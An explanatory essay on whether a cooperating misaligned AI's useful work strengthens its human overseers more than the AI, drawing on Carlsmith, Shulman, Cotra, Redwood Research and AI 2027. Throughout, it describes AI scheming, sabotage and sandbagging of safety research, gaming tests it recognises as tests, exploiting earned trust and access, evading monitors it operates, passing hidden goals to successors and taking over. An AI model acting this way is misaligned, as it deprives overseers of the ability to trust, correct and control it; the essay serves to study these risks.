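# Does useful work by a misaligned AI strengthen its human overseers more than the AI itself?

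## What a cooperating misaligned AI gives and what it gets

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers and users intend, but it can still do good work. If its developer would retrain it or shut it down for openly disobeying, cooperating may serve its goals better than resisting, possibly for a long time. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this cooperation strengthens the AI more than the humans who receive its work.

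Suppose a company trains a model to write software and run experiments. Without anyone at the company knowing, training also gives the model a goal of its own, which is to keep as many copies of itself running as possible. The company would never agree to this, and the model has no realistic way to achieve it by force, so it does the work it is given. For a year it fixes security flaws in the company's servers and in the open-source software they run on. Engineers check the patches and find that they work. The model also runs alignment experiments, which test ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and two of these lead to better methods for catching deceptive models. At the end of the year, the company is pleased with the results, so it gives the model access to systems that were off limits before and part of the job of training the next model.

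Both parties have more in December than they had in January. Whether the humans are safer depends on which of the two gained more.

### Misalignment, scheming and instrumental cooperation

Alignment concerns an AI's motives rather than its skill. An aligned AI may be too stupid to do its job, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* points out. It may also faithfully serve a ruthless scammer. An AI's overseers are the people and institutions that assign and check its work and can stop it.

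Scheming is misalignment plus concealment, though some definitions are stricter than others. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines it as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for incidents outside the laboratory, requires only covert misalignment and gives the example of coding agents that got around guardrails against deleting files, causing the loss of important data. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines a schemer much more narrowly, as an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith's gut estimate was a chance of about 25 percent that a model would be a schemer if it was goal-directed, somewhat more capable than humans, aware of its own situation and trained with the standard methods of the time.

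The model in the example has to roughly fit Carlsmith's definition. An agent that hides one deleted file doesn't need a good reputation in December, but a model that behaves well through thousands of separate tasks for a later payoff has to hold the same goal across all of them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* treats such consistency as a likely feature of the most worrying schemers.

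An AI cooperates instrumentally when it does good work because doing so serves its own ends. This requires no malice. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the AI they use internally, calls scheming a convergent strategy, meaning that many different misaligned goals would favour it, since almost any such goal is easier to achieve if nobody notices it. In a later essay, Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee deciding whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. She weighs how much she could take, her chance of success, what she would have to do along the way and the consequences of failure against how content she is with her salary. Patches and permissions most directly affect the chance of success.

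### Three kinds of worker

Overseers cannot tell from a year of good results why the AI produced them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes several kinds of motive that would all produce the same ideal behaviour in training. When assessing the balance of power, it helps to distinguish three kinds of worker.

A schemer has a long-term goal and chooses where to be useful. Most of its work may be excellent, but it has reason to spoil the part that would hurt its own prospects, either by sabotage (deliberately flawed work meant to escape notice) or sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). Carlsmith considers schemers the most likely misaligned AIs to attempt "early undermining", in which relatively early AIs try to weaken human efforts to align, control and secure later ones.

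An approval-seeker wants a high score, a reward or a satisfied user right away. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems nobody can fully trust, places it in a wider group of "fitness-seekers", which also includes AIs that simply want developers to keep deploying them. Such an AI is often easy to satisfy. Its instances, the separate running copies of the model, share no common goal, and one would readily inform on another for a reward of its own. But an approval-seeker does good work only where somebody might check, so its safety research may turn into what Redwood Research calls Potemkin work, which looks impressive but has little substance.

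A careless AI has no hidden aim. Transformer reports that users of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems in its output that it had not flagged, though it identified them at once when asked. Training may have given such a system few good habits for work that is hard to check.

Only the schemer gains trust in order to exploit it. Carelessness reduces what the humans gain but doesn't make the AI seek power, although other attackers could also exploit a badly secured server. The approval-seeker is harder to classify because, according to Redwood Research, its modest motives may not last. A single instance that picks up an ambitious goal could spread it to others through shared memory files, and an outside party could win the cooperation of the rest by promising rewards. Real systems may also mix all of these motives, so a company that has ruled out a pure schemer could still have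 an AI that behaves like one.

### What the overseers receive

The most tangible product is repaired software. Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 security-sensitive bugs, which it fixed in Firefox 148. It then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150 shipped with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities, according to the Mozilla statement in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). These fixes work the same whatever the motives of the model that found the flaws. Humans have checked and accepted them, and can keep using them even if they stop trusting the model.

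Finding a flaw banks nothing yet. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found in open-source software, and the numbers shrink at each stage:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some sent without outside review | 5,087 |
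| Known to be patched | 629 |

About 94 percent of the models' findings that people checked were correct, and Anthropic says human review limits the rate of disclosure. About one in eight reported flaws has a known patch, and a patch protects only those who install it. Until users install a patch, the flaw is useful to anyone who knows about it or can find it again, including the AI.

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith lists other things AI labour could provide besides code and patches, including experiments on how to shape AI motives, tools that watch for rogue AI activity or detect manipulation, better forecasts of risk, and technical means for rival developers to verify that each is keeping an agreement. The first of these belongs to automated alignment research, which is research by AI systems on how to make AI systems pursue intended goals. Its products range from code that anyone can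 run to arguments that people can judge only by thinking about them, so some are easier to check than others.

A cooperating misaligned AI could also provide evidence of danger. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that even if AI researchers never solve the alignment problem, their experiments could show how hard it is and so help justify slower AI development. A schemer would presumably be least willing to provide this kind of evidence, since it might concern the schemer itself.

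### What the AI receives

The first thing a misaligned AI gains by cooperating is a clean record, and most of its other gains follow from that. After a year of sound patches, a company has some reason to review the next batch less closely, assign longer tasks and give the AI access to more of its systems. To the overseers, this is ordinary good management. But a schemer would produce the same record as an honest model, at least on work that people can check, so the record is weaker evidence about motives than it appears.

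Dependence grows alongside access. Integration is how much people rely on an AI's continued operation for work they depend on, and figures from OpenAI suggest it can rise quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of the company's Codex agents in its research department, measured by the text they generated, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. In June the agents still put in less effort than the human researchers. By September they logged 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Fortune (2026) reports that several internal teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work.

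These figures measure reliance on the agents, which falls short of giving them power. In the same Fortune article, OpenAI states that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. More than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Integration does, however, make it more disruptive to switch the agents off, as more teams forget how to work without them.

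The AI may also get to shape its successors. Transformer notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say their frontier models have contributed to their own development. A model that writes training environments or grades answers for the next model has some influence over what that model becomes, and even a model with no plan may pass on its blind spots.

### Why relative power matters

None of these gains directly cancels another. The company in the example has better defences than before, but it could still be more vulnerable to the model, which also has better access.

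Power in a conflict is relative, so people can gain in absolute terms without becoming much stronger against an AI. A new medicine, for example, makes people better off but hardly affects whether they could stop an AI that resisted them. Carlsmith includes such benefits under "backdrop capacity" but expects their effect on the risk of losing control to be diffuse. He mainly describes a race between a capability loop, in which AI labour makes AI more capable, and a safety loop, in which AI labour makes people better at handling capable AI. Safety depends on whether the safety loop can outpace the capability loop or hold it back.

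### A simple account of gains and losses

Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning a conflict with its overseers if one broke out, where winning means gaining lasting control that the overseers tried to deny it. A period of cooperation lowers *p* by an amount *h*, the human gains, and raises it by an amount *a*, the AI's gains:

*p* after = *p* before − *h* + *a*

The overseers come out ahead if *h* exceeds *a*.

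These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* for a real system. Suppose the model in the example starts the year with a *p* of 2 percent. The patches close off some of its routes to power and bring *p* down to 1.2 percent, so *h* is 0.8 percentage points. The new access in December opens other routes and brings *p* up to 3 percent, so *a* is 1.8 points. The AI's chances rose by half over the year, even though every patch was genuine. If the company had installed the patches and refused the access, *p* would have stayed at 1.2 percent, so the overseers in this example lost ground because they granted the access.

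This accounting leaves some things out. *h* and *a* interact: a patch may fix a vulnerability that new access would have let the AI exploit, so the split between them can depend on the order of events even though the total does not. Sabotaged work can make *h* negative. *p* may also rise because the developer builds a more capable model, but that rise counts toward *a* only to the extent that the AI's own labour or influence caused it. Finally, *p* is the chance of winning a conflict, not the chance that one occurs, which depends on whether the AI prefers to wait or to act.

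### Who "the AI itself" is

The size of *a* depends on whose chances it describes. At its narrowest, it covers a single instance, which may exist for one task and then end. More broadly, it covers the model, meaning all the instances that run on the same trained network. At its broadest, it also covers successors, meaning later models whose goals are similar enough that their victory would serve the earlier model's ends.

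Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a scenario in which a misaligned AI works for its developer and may get little in return. In March 2028, a fictional model called CoCo-Q mostly does what its developer asks, though it occasionally sabotages research that might expose it. It never tries to take over, because no opportunity looks worth the risk. That December the company deploys CoCo-R, a more capable misaligned model, and an AI takeover eventually follows. CoCo-Q benefits from this only if CoCo-R or some later model is willing to further its goals. Redwood Research considers three ways that might happen and doubts all of them. The successor might share CoCo-Q's goals by default, but this wouldn't help an AI that cares about its own survival or welfare. A successor that took over might reward earlier help, but the two cannot agree on terms beforehand. CoCo-Q might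 secretly train the successor to share its goals, but it would have to avoid detection while solving an alignment problem that its own developer failed to solve.

For the overseers, a takeover by CoCo-R is a defeat whether or not CoCo-Q would have welcomed it. Their *p* therefore has to cover every misaligned AI that could use the trust and access built up during the cooperation. CoCo-Q's own estimate covers only takeovers it would welcome, so it may be far lower. Redwood Research calls a misaligned AI "early" when its chance of securing significant control of the future, alone or through its successors, is no more than about 1 percent. Such an AI may have little to gain from the access it wins, but later models can inherit that access if the company extends its trust from one model to the next.

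### Three positions

Optimists hold that the work strengthens the overseers (*h*) more than the AI (*a*), because patches, tools and safety research stay in human hands and make each later AI easier to control. Critics hold the reverse, because trust, access and dependence build up with every good result and are harder to take back than to give. A third group doubts that *h* is large, because a scheming AI will withhold or sabotage the safety work that matters most, and an AI that is merely careless or eager to please may produce worthless work there too.

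## The case that the work strengthens humans more

Joe Carlsmith, now a researcher at Anthropic, made the fullest case for the optimists in *AI for AI safety* and *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, both from 2025. If AI labour greatly speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on a small number of slow humans, he expects those humans to run out of time. He therefore wants AIs to do safety work too, without waiting for a human breakthrough in alignment. Most of his argument applies to any AI whose motives are uncertain. He also defends getting safety work out of an AI that is probably scheming, but only briefly and reluctantly.

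### What AI labour could strengthen

Carlsmith divides humanity's ability to cope with dangerous AI into three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when going ahead would be too dangerous.

Safety progress includes research on AI motives and also hardening the outside world so that a rogue AI has fewer ways to gain power. For example, an AI that wants to copy itself out of a data centre may look for a flaw in the software that guards it. Patching removes such flaws one at a time, and nobody knows how many remain. With formal verification, an engineer writes down exactly what the software must never do, such as release a file without the right key, and someone then proves mathematically that the software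 cannot do it. People take a long time to write these proofs, but AI labour could produce them much faster. A small, separate program checks every step, so a schemer could write both the code and the proof without anyone having to trust it. Carlsmith thinks that if AI labour could verify enough code in this way, it could radically improve cybersecurity across the world. The routes that a proof closes are closed to later AIs as well, although a proof covers only what the engineer thought to write down and does nothing about an employee who gives away a password.

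Risk evaluation already uses AI labour. *Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, describes how automated auditing works. Researchers give an "auditing agent" a scenario to investigate, such as one in which a model will be shut down unless it harms people. The agent tries to get the model to misbehave, and a separate AI judges the result. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was better aligned than Sonnet 4.5, from September, which was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May. Leike calls the method "very imperfect", although it was the best his team had. One weakness is that a model may notice it is being tested. Leike's best guess was that such awareness explained only a small part of the improvement. The weakness matters more with a schemer, which would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected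 an audit.

Capability restraint often fails because rivals cannot check on each other. Suppose two companies would each stop training larger models if they knew the other had stopped, but neither will let the other's inspectors see its trade secrets. A monitoring mechanism in the chips could report how much computing power a company was using without revealing what it was for. Carlsmith includes on-chip monitoring and privacy-preserving inspection among the technologies AI labour could help develop. Engineers on both sides could try to break the design before relying on it. Carlsmith also mentions using AI in the armed forces to enforce limits on AI development, which he considers unusually dangerous. If the AI were a schemer, this military role could easily strengthen it more than its overseers.

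These examples differ in how much they require people to trust the AI. Overseers can check a proof mechanically and test a chip design by attacking it, but an AI in command of weapons has to be trustworthy at the moment it acts.

### The safety feedback loop

Carlsmith explains how the gains could build on each other by comparing two levels of capability. The capability frontier is the most capable AI that a developer has built. The safety range extends up to the most capable AI that the developer could handle safely. While the frontier is inside the range, the developer can use its best models to work on the three security factors. Their work widens the range, so the developer can safely use a more capable model, which can do more safety work.

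The same models can also advance the frontier. The developer stays safe if the range grows faster than the frontier, or if the developer holds the frontier in place until the range catches up. The drawback of holding it in place is that safety work then has to rely on existing models, so the loop no longer reinforces itself.

Progress in alignment doesn't by itself show that the range is growing fast enough. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This is one observer's overall impression, but it shows how a developer could measure steady improvement that is still too slow.

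Another objection, from a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, is that each developer has its own frontier and its own safety range, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had noted this elsewhere and had deliberately kept the model simple. The loop can protect everyone only if its products spread. A secure operating system protects its users against a rival company's rogue model too, while a better way to train one company's AI helps nobody else until others adopt it.

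Some earlier plans for AI safety relied on a "pivotal act", a single decisive action that humans would use a powerful AI to carry out. Carlsmith thinks that very many smaller improvements could be enough instead, and he quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in 2022 that no particular act needs to be pivotal. This makes the optimistic case easier to apply to schemers, because overseers who need only many modest pieces of work can choose pieces they can check and never have to depend entirely on one large task.

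Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, made a similar case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She pointed out that cars made new crimes possible, but the police have cars too. She is fairly optimistic that early systems could help to align and control the next generation, which could then do the same for the one after it. Her interviewer, Wiblin, describes this as the safety plan of every major AI company.

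### The sweet spot

A schemer that could already take over would have little reason to keep working for its overseers. Carlsmith's plan therefore depends on what he calls the sweet spot, a stage at which AIs are capable enough to improve the security factors radically, but any attempt they made to disempower humanity would have at most a trivial chance of success. In terms of the earlier account, the AI's chance of winning (*p*) is close to zero while the humans' gain from its work (*h*) may be large.

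Whether an AI is in the sweet spot depends on the humans' countermeasures as well as on its abilities. A model that could escape from a badly secured company might be unable to escape from a well-secured one. Some of the AI's work, such as verified software and better monitoring, therefore extends the sweet spot to more capable models. The sweet spot may also begin at different levels of capability for different kinds of work. Carlsmith suggests that an AI might be able to help rivals coordinate before it could do good alignment research.

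He wants developers to reach this stage, stay there as long as possible and use the time for an enormous amount of safety work. If they can take only one long pause, he argues, they would gain more from pausing at this stage than earlier, because they could use AI labour during the pause. If they pause later, they will be working with AIs that could already overpower them.

Carlsmith sees a problem with this timing, because developers who race to the edge of danger while promising to stop at the last moment "justifiably invite skepticism". Earlier pauses could also make later ones easier by giving people practice in coordinating them. He therefore treats the sweet spot as one possible time to concentrate restraint and doesn't claim that developers should save all of it until then.

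He calls the stage beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on them not wanting to. Safety work might continue there if humans had learned enough about shaping AI motives, but a known schemer could not safely keep working, because its motives have gone wrong.

### The alignment MVP

In 2022, while at OpenAI, Leike gave this strategy a concrete goal, which was to build a minimum viable product (MVP) for alignment. In software, an MVP is a first version of a product that is just good enough to use. Leike's equivalent is an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AIs. In Carlsmith's version, an alignment MVP safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

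Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human that pursues the goals people intend. On the first route, humans work out how to build it by themselves. On the second, they build an alignment MVP and then finish the work with its help. Building the MVP should be no harder than building the superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could do alignment research safely and would therefore count as an MVP. Let *M* be all the systems that would serve as an alignment MVP, and *S* all the aligned superintelligences. Everything in *S* is also in *M*, so:

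difficulty of the easiest system in *M* ≤ difficulty of the easiest system in *S*

If humans could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could also build an alignment MVP. But they might be able to build a good enough AI researcher without being able to finish the research themselves.

The inequality doesn't show whether either task is possible or how much easier the MVP is. Carlsmith believes it is much easier because he expects superintelligence to create problems of its own, but he accepts that others could dispute this. A company might also build a genuine alignment MVP without being able to tell it apart from a schemer that does equally impressive work.

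The safety of an alignment MVP could depend partly on humans who review its research and step in when they find a problem. Joshua Clymer, whose analysis Carlsmith cites, focuses on a later milestone, an AI that people trust enough to replace human researchers. A scheming AI might contribute useful work well before that milestone, but it could not safely replace the researchers.

Sam Bowman of Anthropic has described having AI do alignment work as making it "do our homework". Critics use similar language to suggest that researchers are avoiding their responsibilities. Carlsmith answers that nobody makes this complaint when AI does cancer research or writes code, and he sees no reason to treat alignment differently just because humans had expected to do it themselves.

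By January 2026, Leike thought an automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and could run many standard experiments mostly by itself. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. The poll shows that the managers valued the tools, but it is weaker evidence of how much the research had improved. Leike also warned that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what their models produced.

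### Why checked work could help even if the AI is scheming

The optimistic case for schemers relies on some work remaining useful after people stop trusting the model that did it. In the earlier example, the patches cut *p* from 2 percent to 1.2 percent before the new access in December raised it to 3 percent. If the company discovers the model's hidden goal in February and takes back all that access, *p* falls back to 1.2 percent because the patches still protect the company. The overseers are then safer than they were when the model started, even though it was deceiving them the whole time.

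This outcome depends on the company finding out in time and being able to reverse what it granted. Between December and February, the model would have had a 3 percent chance of winning if it had fought. But the example shows why a schemer's good work needn't be wasted. Work the company already has can also help against later models, including ones that share none of the schemer's goals.

How much the company gains in the long run depends heavily on the kind of work the AI does. A working patch or a valid proof is useful regardless of the AI's reputation. But if humans accept a written argument that the next model is safe mainly because the AI has been right before, they have to reconsider it once they learn that the AI was scheming.

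Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies risks from advanced AI, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that training would make it very difficult for a scheming AI to avoid doing useful work for its overseers. Models learn through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers so that it produces better-scoring answers. If humans can recognise good work and reward it, training will change an AI that produces bad work until it improves. Shulman imagines AIs that are secretly planning a revolt but must give their overseers plans for suppressing one, and every plan must look good to the humans who judge it.

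Shulman's interviewer compared a misaligned AI doing useful work to a Soviet spy on the Manhattan Project, who could do excellent physics while passing on secrets. Shulman replied that the spy's job was not sabotage, and that nobody was rewiring the spy's brain after each good or bad piece of work. This is a good answer to the idea that an AI could simply refuse to help, but the spy did real harm without doing bad physics. An AI could similarly produce everything its overseers asked for and still look for other ways to act against them. Shulman's argument therefore holds only if the humans keep control of the servers while the work continues.

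Training also rewards only what humans can judge. If a program looks excellent but contains a backdoor that nobody notices, the AI gets credit for the backdoor too. Shulman answers that people can confirm much more than they can produce, especially when they can test the result directly. In one of his examples, researchers give an AI control of the keyboard of a computer with no network connection and ask it to break into the system and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, they know the attack worked, even if they don't understand how. They can then change the defences and try again.

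Similar tests could improve the tools for catching schemers. Shulman suggests training an AI to say that the sky is green while a lie detector reads its internal activity, then continuing the training to see whether the AI learns to fool the detector. If it does, researchers know they cannot rely on that detector, and they have evidence that could persuade a government to hold back development. Anthropic similarly argues that when AI is used to fix measurable alignment failures, a benchmark can catch errors that flawed human judgement might miss.

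Carlsmith expects automated research to be particularly useful here, because experiments on AI models can run at computer speed. Researchers could give some models a hidden goal, ask an AI to build a detector, and test the detector on models the AI has never seen. They would know which models had the hidden goal, so they could tell if the detector failed, however persuasive the AI's report was. The same approach works for methods that help people judge research beyond their expertise. Carlsmith proposes keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then testing whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reproduce them.

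These experiments could give overseers better tools even if a schemer helped design them, but they would not prove that the tools work on the schemer itself. The schemer might build a detector that finds the goals researchers planted but misses goals like its own, which arose unintentionally. Overseers can reduce this risk by using several kinds of test model and having other AIs attack the detector, but they cannot know in advance how closely a planted goal resembles a natural one.

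Shulman calls this arrangement a "second saving throw", a term from role-playing games for another chance to escape harm. The first chance is that early AIs turn out not to have bad motives. If they do have them, humans might still get the remaining alignment problems solved before the AIs can use their "spare time" to plan a takeover. To improve the odds, he would rather have many weaker models work separately on small parts of a problem than give the whole problem to a more capable one. This would slow the research but make it harder for any one model to develop a serious attack.

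In 2023 Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at about one in four or one in five. He attributed roughly similar shares of his remaining optimism to safety work done beforehand and to this last-minute use of AI labour, which he called a "genuinely terrifying process". These are personal judgements, which he said varied from day to day. His view shows that someone can believe a schemer's work would help humans on balance and still regard relying on it as an emergency measure.

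### Three routes past scheming

Carlsmith takes a similar view. He describes three ways to automate alignment research despite the possibility of scheming, and he prefers either of the first two to the third.

The first AIs good enough to do alignment research might not scheme. In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and he expected the first AIs capable of this research to resemble them if progress was fast. Alignment research serves a long-term goal, but an individual AI could work on short tasks without having such a goal itself. Some people he has spoken to believe instead that any AI able to do serious science would scheme by default. If they are right, humans won't be able to rely on non-scheming AIs for the research just when AI labour becomes most useful.

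If scheming arises, developers might be able to detect it and train a model without it. They wouldn't need a full alignment MVP for this, since less capable AIs could help with the experiments.

The last possibility is to get safe research out of AIs that are still scheming. Carlsmith writes that this idea "should scare us" and that developers heading towards it should first look for another plan, such as holding back AI development. If they go ahead anyway, he says they need checks strong enough to show that the research is both good and free of sabotage. They also need ways to stop the AI from withholding its best work, because a reviewer who can spot a bad proposal may not know that a better one exists. And they have to block the AI's other dangerous options, including escaping, manipulating people and exploiting anything the research itself makes possible.

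Under these conditions, Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that people can test by experiment or check with formal methods than about research they can judge only by thinking about it. He would use schemers only as a "temporary measure", until the research let developers rule out scheming in the AIs they used later. Without that limit, developers would have to keep their defences ahead of the AI indefinitely, because a single serious failure would be enough for the AI.

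Cotra points out that a possible schemer might have a reason to do a job badly even when the job seems less risky than alignment research. If asked to help with defences against biological weapons, for example, it might want to keep the option of threatening people with such a weapon. Overseers therefore cannot make the arrangement safe just by avoiding alignment research, and still have to be able to check the work, whatever its subject.

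### Whether the sweet spot exists

All of this assumes that AIs become very useful for safety before they become able to take over. Carlsmith accepts that this may be false. One of the earliest commenters on Leike's proposal, in the forum discussion *A minimal viable product for alignment*, called AI help a significant part of their optimism about alignment, but warned that AIs might become catastrophically dangerous before they solved the problem.

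Transformer doubts that there is a sweet spot because AI capabilities are dual-use: the same skills can help or harm. This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't rule out the sweet spot as Carlsmith defines it. An AI that can find software flaws can probably exploit some of them, yet it may still be far from able to defeat everyone who would try to stop it. At least for defensive work like Mozilla's repairs to Firefox, AI became very useful before it could disempower humanity. The Firefox case is much weaker evidence about the hardest alignment research, which may require an AI with far more dangerous abilities.

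Even if the sweet spot exists, it could pass too quickly. Cotra thinks the plan needs a period of at least six months or a year in which AIs can greatly speed up safety research without being uncontrollably powerful. If AI went from roughly human ability to extreme superintelligence in days or weeks, people might not notice the period before it ended. AIs might also become superb at making AI more capable while remaining poor at most other work, which would give companies a year's warning but little useful help.

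Some of the delay comes from people and physical processes, so faster AI labour would not remove it. The backlog of unpatched flaws in open-source software is an early example. An AI could produce a decade's worth of good security research in a few months, and people could still have most of it left to review when a more dangerous model arrived. Cotra recommends starting early on whatever will take longest, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, instead of leaving it for AIs to do later.

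Developers can lengthen the sweet spot by strengthening their countermeasures or slowing the development of more capable AI. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, told Transformer that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options" than automating safety research. He may be right, but the work could still arrive too late, and a schemer's contribution would be no easier to check.

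## The case that trust and dependence strengthen the AI more

Critics of the optimistic case can accept that every patch works and still worry about the trust, access and dependence that follow. The optimists' example ends well because the company discovers the hidden goal and revokes the model's access in time. Critics expect a real company to discover the goal too late, or to depend on the model too heavily to act on the discovery.

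### How good work could turn into power

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the Oxford philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which smarter machines keep proving safer over a long period. Self-driving cars have fewer accidents as their navigation improves, and military robots that aim better kill fewer bystanders. Researchers then test a more general AI in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world, and its behaviour improves as they make it smarter. When they let it out, it turns on them. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". The AI cooperates while it is weak because that is its best option, but once it is strong enough, it does better by turning on them. Its behaviour may therefore keep improving until then.

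One AI can earn trust that a later AI uses. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, an AI deliberately malfunctions in a way that reassures its engineers. They shut it down, believe they have learned something from the failure, and place more trust in the next system, which has similar goals.

Bostrom's AI becomes powerful mainly because researchers make it smarter. Useful work matters more in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence would perform well because doing a good job is a good way to get it. Such systems might make money for their owners, or give policy advice sensible enough that officials consult them more often. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best strategy for getting influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would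 produce these systems, but he found it very plausible that it would by default.

In a later interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano gave two reasons why people might eventually be unable to undo this kind of delegation. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems together would be powerful enough to stop them. A company could face the first problem long before the second.

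The work can also make the AI more capable. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), imagines a company called Magma that trains a model, Alex, largely by rewarding behaviour that human judges like. Magma then sets hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research. The copies design more efficient chips, which let Magma run more copies, and they earn money that Magma can spend on hardware. Their research on AI also improves how each copy thinks. Magma's researchers gradually lose track of the details, and Cotra compares them to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They end up rewarding Alex for crude results such as rising profits.

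Cotra concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race ahead, this training method keeps working as models grow, and companies take only basic precautions against one. She makes the assumptions about racing and precautions to see what would follow, without claiming they are true. Her account therefore supports the critics mainly when overseers are careless.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, tells a similar story. Staff at a fictional company, OpenBrain, are reluctant to take strategic advice from a model called Agent-3, but they defer to it more as its short-term suggestions work out. Its successor, Agent-4, soon has significant control over the company's daily operations. It also runs the company's cybersecurity, because it is an exceptional hacker and OpenBrain is afraid of Chinese spies. Safety researchers then find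 signs that Agent-4 is working against them. They want to stop using it, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

The story is a useful illustration of the critics' case because OpenBrain had a sensible reason for each responsibility it handed over. But it is a scenario, and in one of its two endings the company shuts Agent-4 down, as AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts. So even in this story, heavy dependence on the AI doesn't determine who wins.

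The critics' case rests on four asymmetries between the humans' gains and the AI's: what a good record proves, who operates the defences, how quickly each side can use its gains, and who chooses when to fight.

### A good record shows ability better than motive

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a good record should change a company's mind:

odds of scheming after = odds of scheming before × (chance of this record from a schemer ÷ chance of this record from an aligned AI)

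The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the record says almost nothing about scheming.

Suppose the company initially sees a 10 percent chance that its model is a schemer. An aligned model of the same ability would have a 99 percent chance of producing a year of good patches, and a schemer waiting for a better opportunity would have a 98 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is about 0.99, so a year of good patches lowers the probability of scheming from 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

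The same record is strong evidence of the model's ability. Suppose the company initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the model was good at security work. If a capable model would produce this record 90 percent of the time and an incapable one only 1 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 90, and the company can now be about 99 percent sure that the model is capable. Its managers are right to be much more confident in December than in January, as long as they remember that the evidence is about the model's skill.

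A longer record can be better evidence of motive if schemers sometimes slip. Suppose a schemer has a 0.1 percent chance of giving itself away on each task and an aligned model never looks guilty. After 1,000 tasks, the schemer has only a 37 percent chance of a clean record, so a clean record lowers the probability of scheming from 10 percent to about 4 percent. This evidence depends on the schemer continuing to take risks. Cotra warns that if a developer penalises each slip it catches, training may make the model more patient. A clean record would then be weaker evidence against scheming.

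Overseers can also try to tempt the model, for example by making it seem that nobody is watching. This works only if the model believes the situation is real. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, collects evidence that models often don't. In about 1 percent of transcripts from tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned that it might be in a test, but probes of its internal activity found signs of such awareness in 29 percent. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, misaligned behaviour increased modestly, so some of the model's good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising the test. The most informative test would give the AI a real chance to take over, which nobody can safely do.

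Optimists can reply that a company can give a model access without trusting it. The company can let the model propose changes to its servers while other software tests each change and an engineer approves it. The company then needs to know that the model is skilled and the checks are sound, but it doesn't have to judge the model's motives.

This is a good answer for work like patching, but it is harder to follow in practice because people become less careful. Lermen points to research on other kinds of automation, in which people double-check less after the first few good results. *AI 2027* describes the same thing happening with shopping. At first, most people won't let an AI buy anything without asking, but small automatic purchases become normal as the AIs prove reliable. There are also kinds of access for which no check can adequately replace trust. If the model helps to train its successor,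 an engineer may be unable to tell whether it has passed on a hidden goal. A company that followed the optimists' reply would have to turn down some of the AI's help, possibly including the help it most wants.

### Defences that work only while the AI cooperates

If the model turns hostile, a patched server stays patched, but a company that relies on the model to watch the server for intruders loses that protection just when it needs it. The hostile model also has full details of how the alarms work.

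Such a defence can be valuable and still not help the overseers in a conflict with this model. In the running example, the AI's chance of winning (*p*) is 1.2 percent once the patches are in place. Suppose the model also runs a monitoring service that stops half of all outside attacks. *p* stays at 1.2 percent because the model won't report itself, and it rises if running the service gives the model access that it didn't have before.

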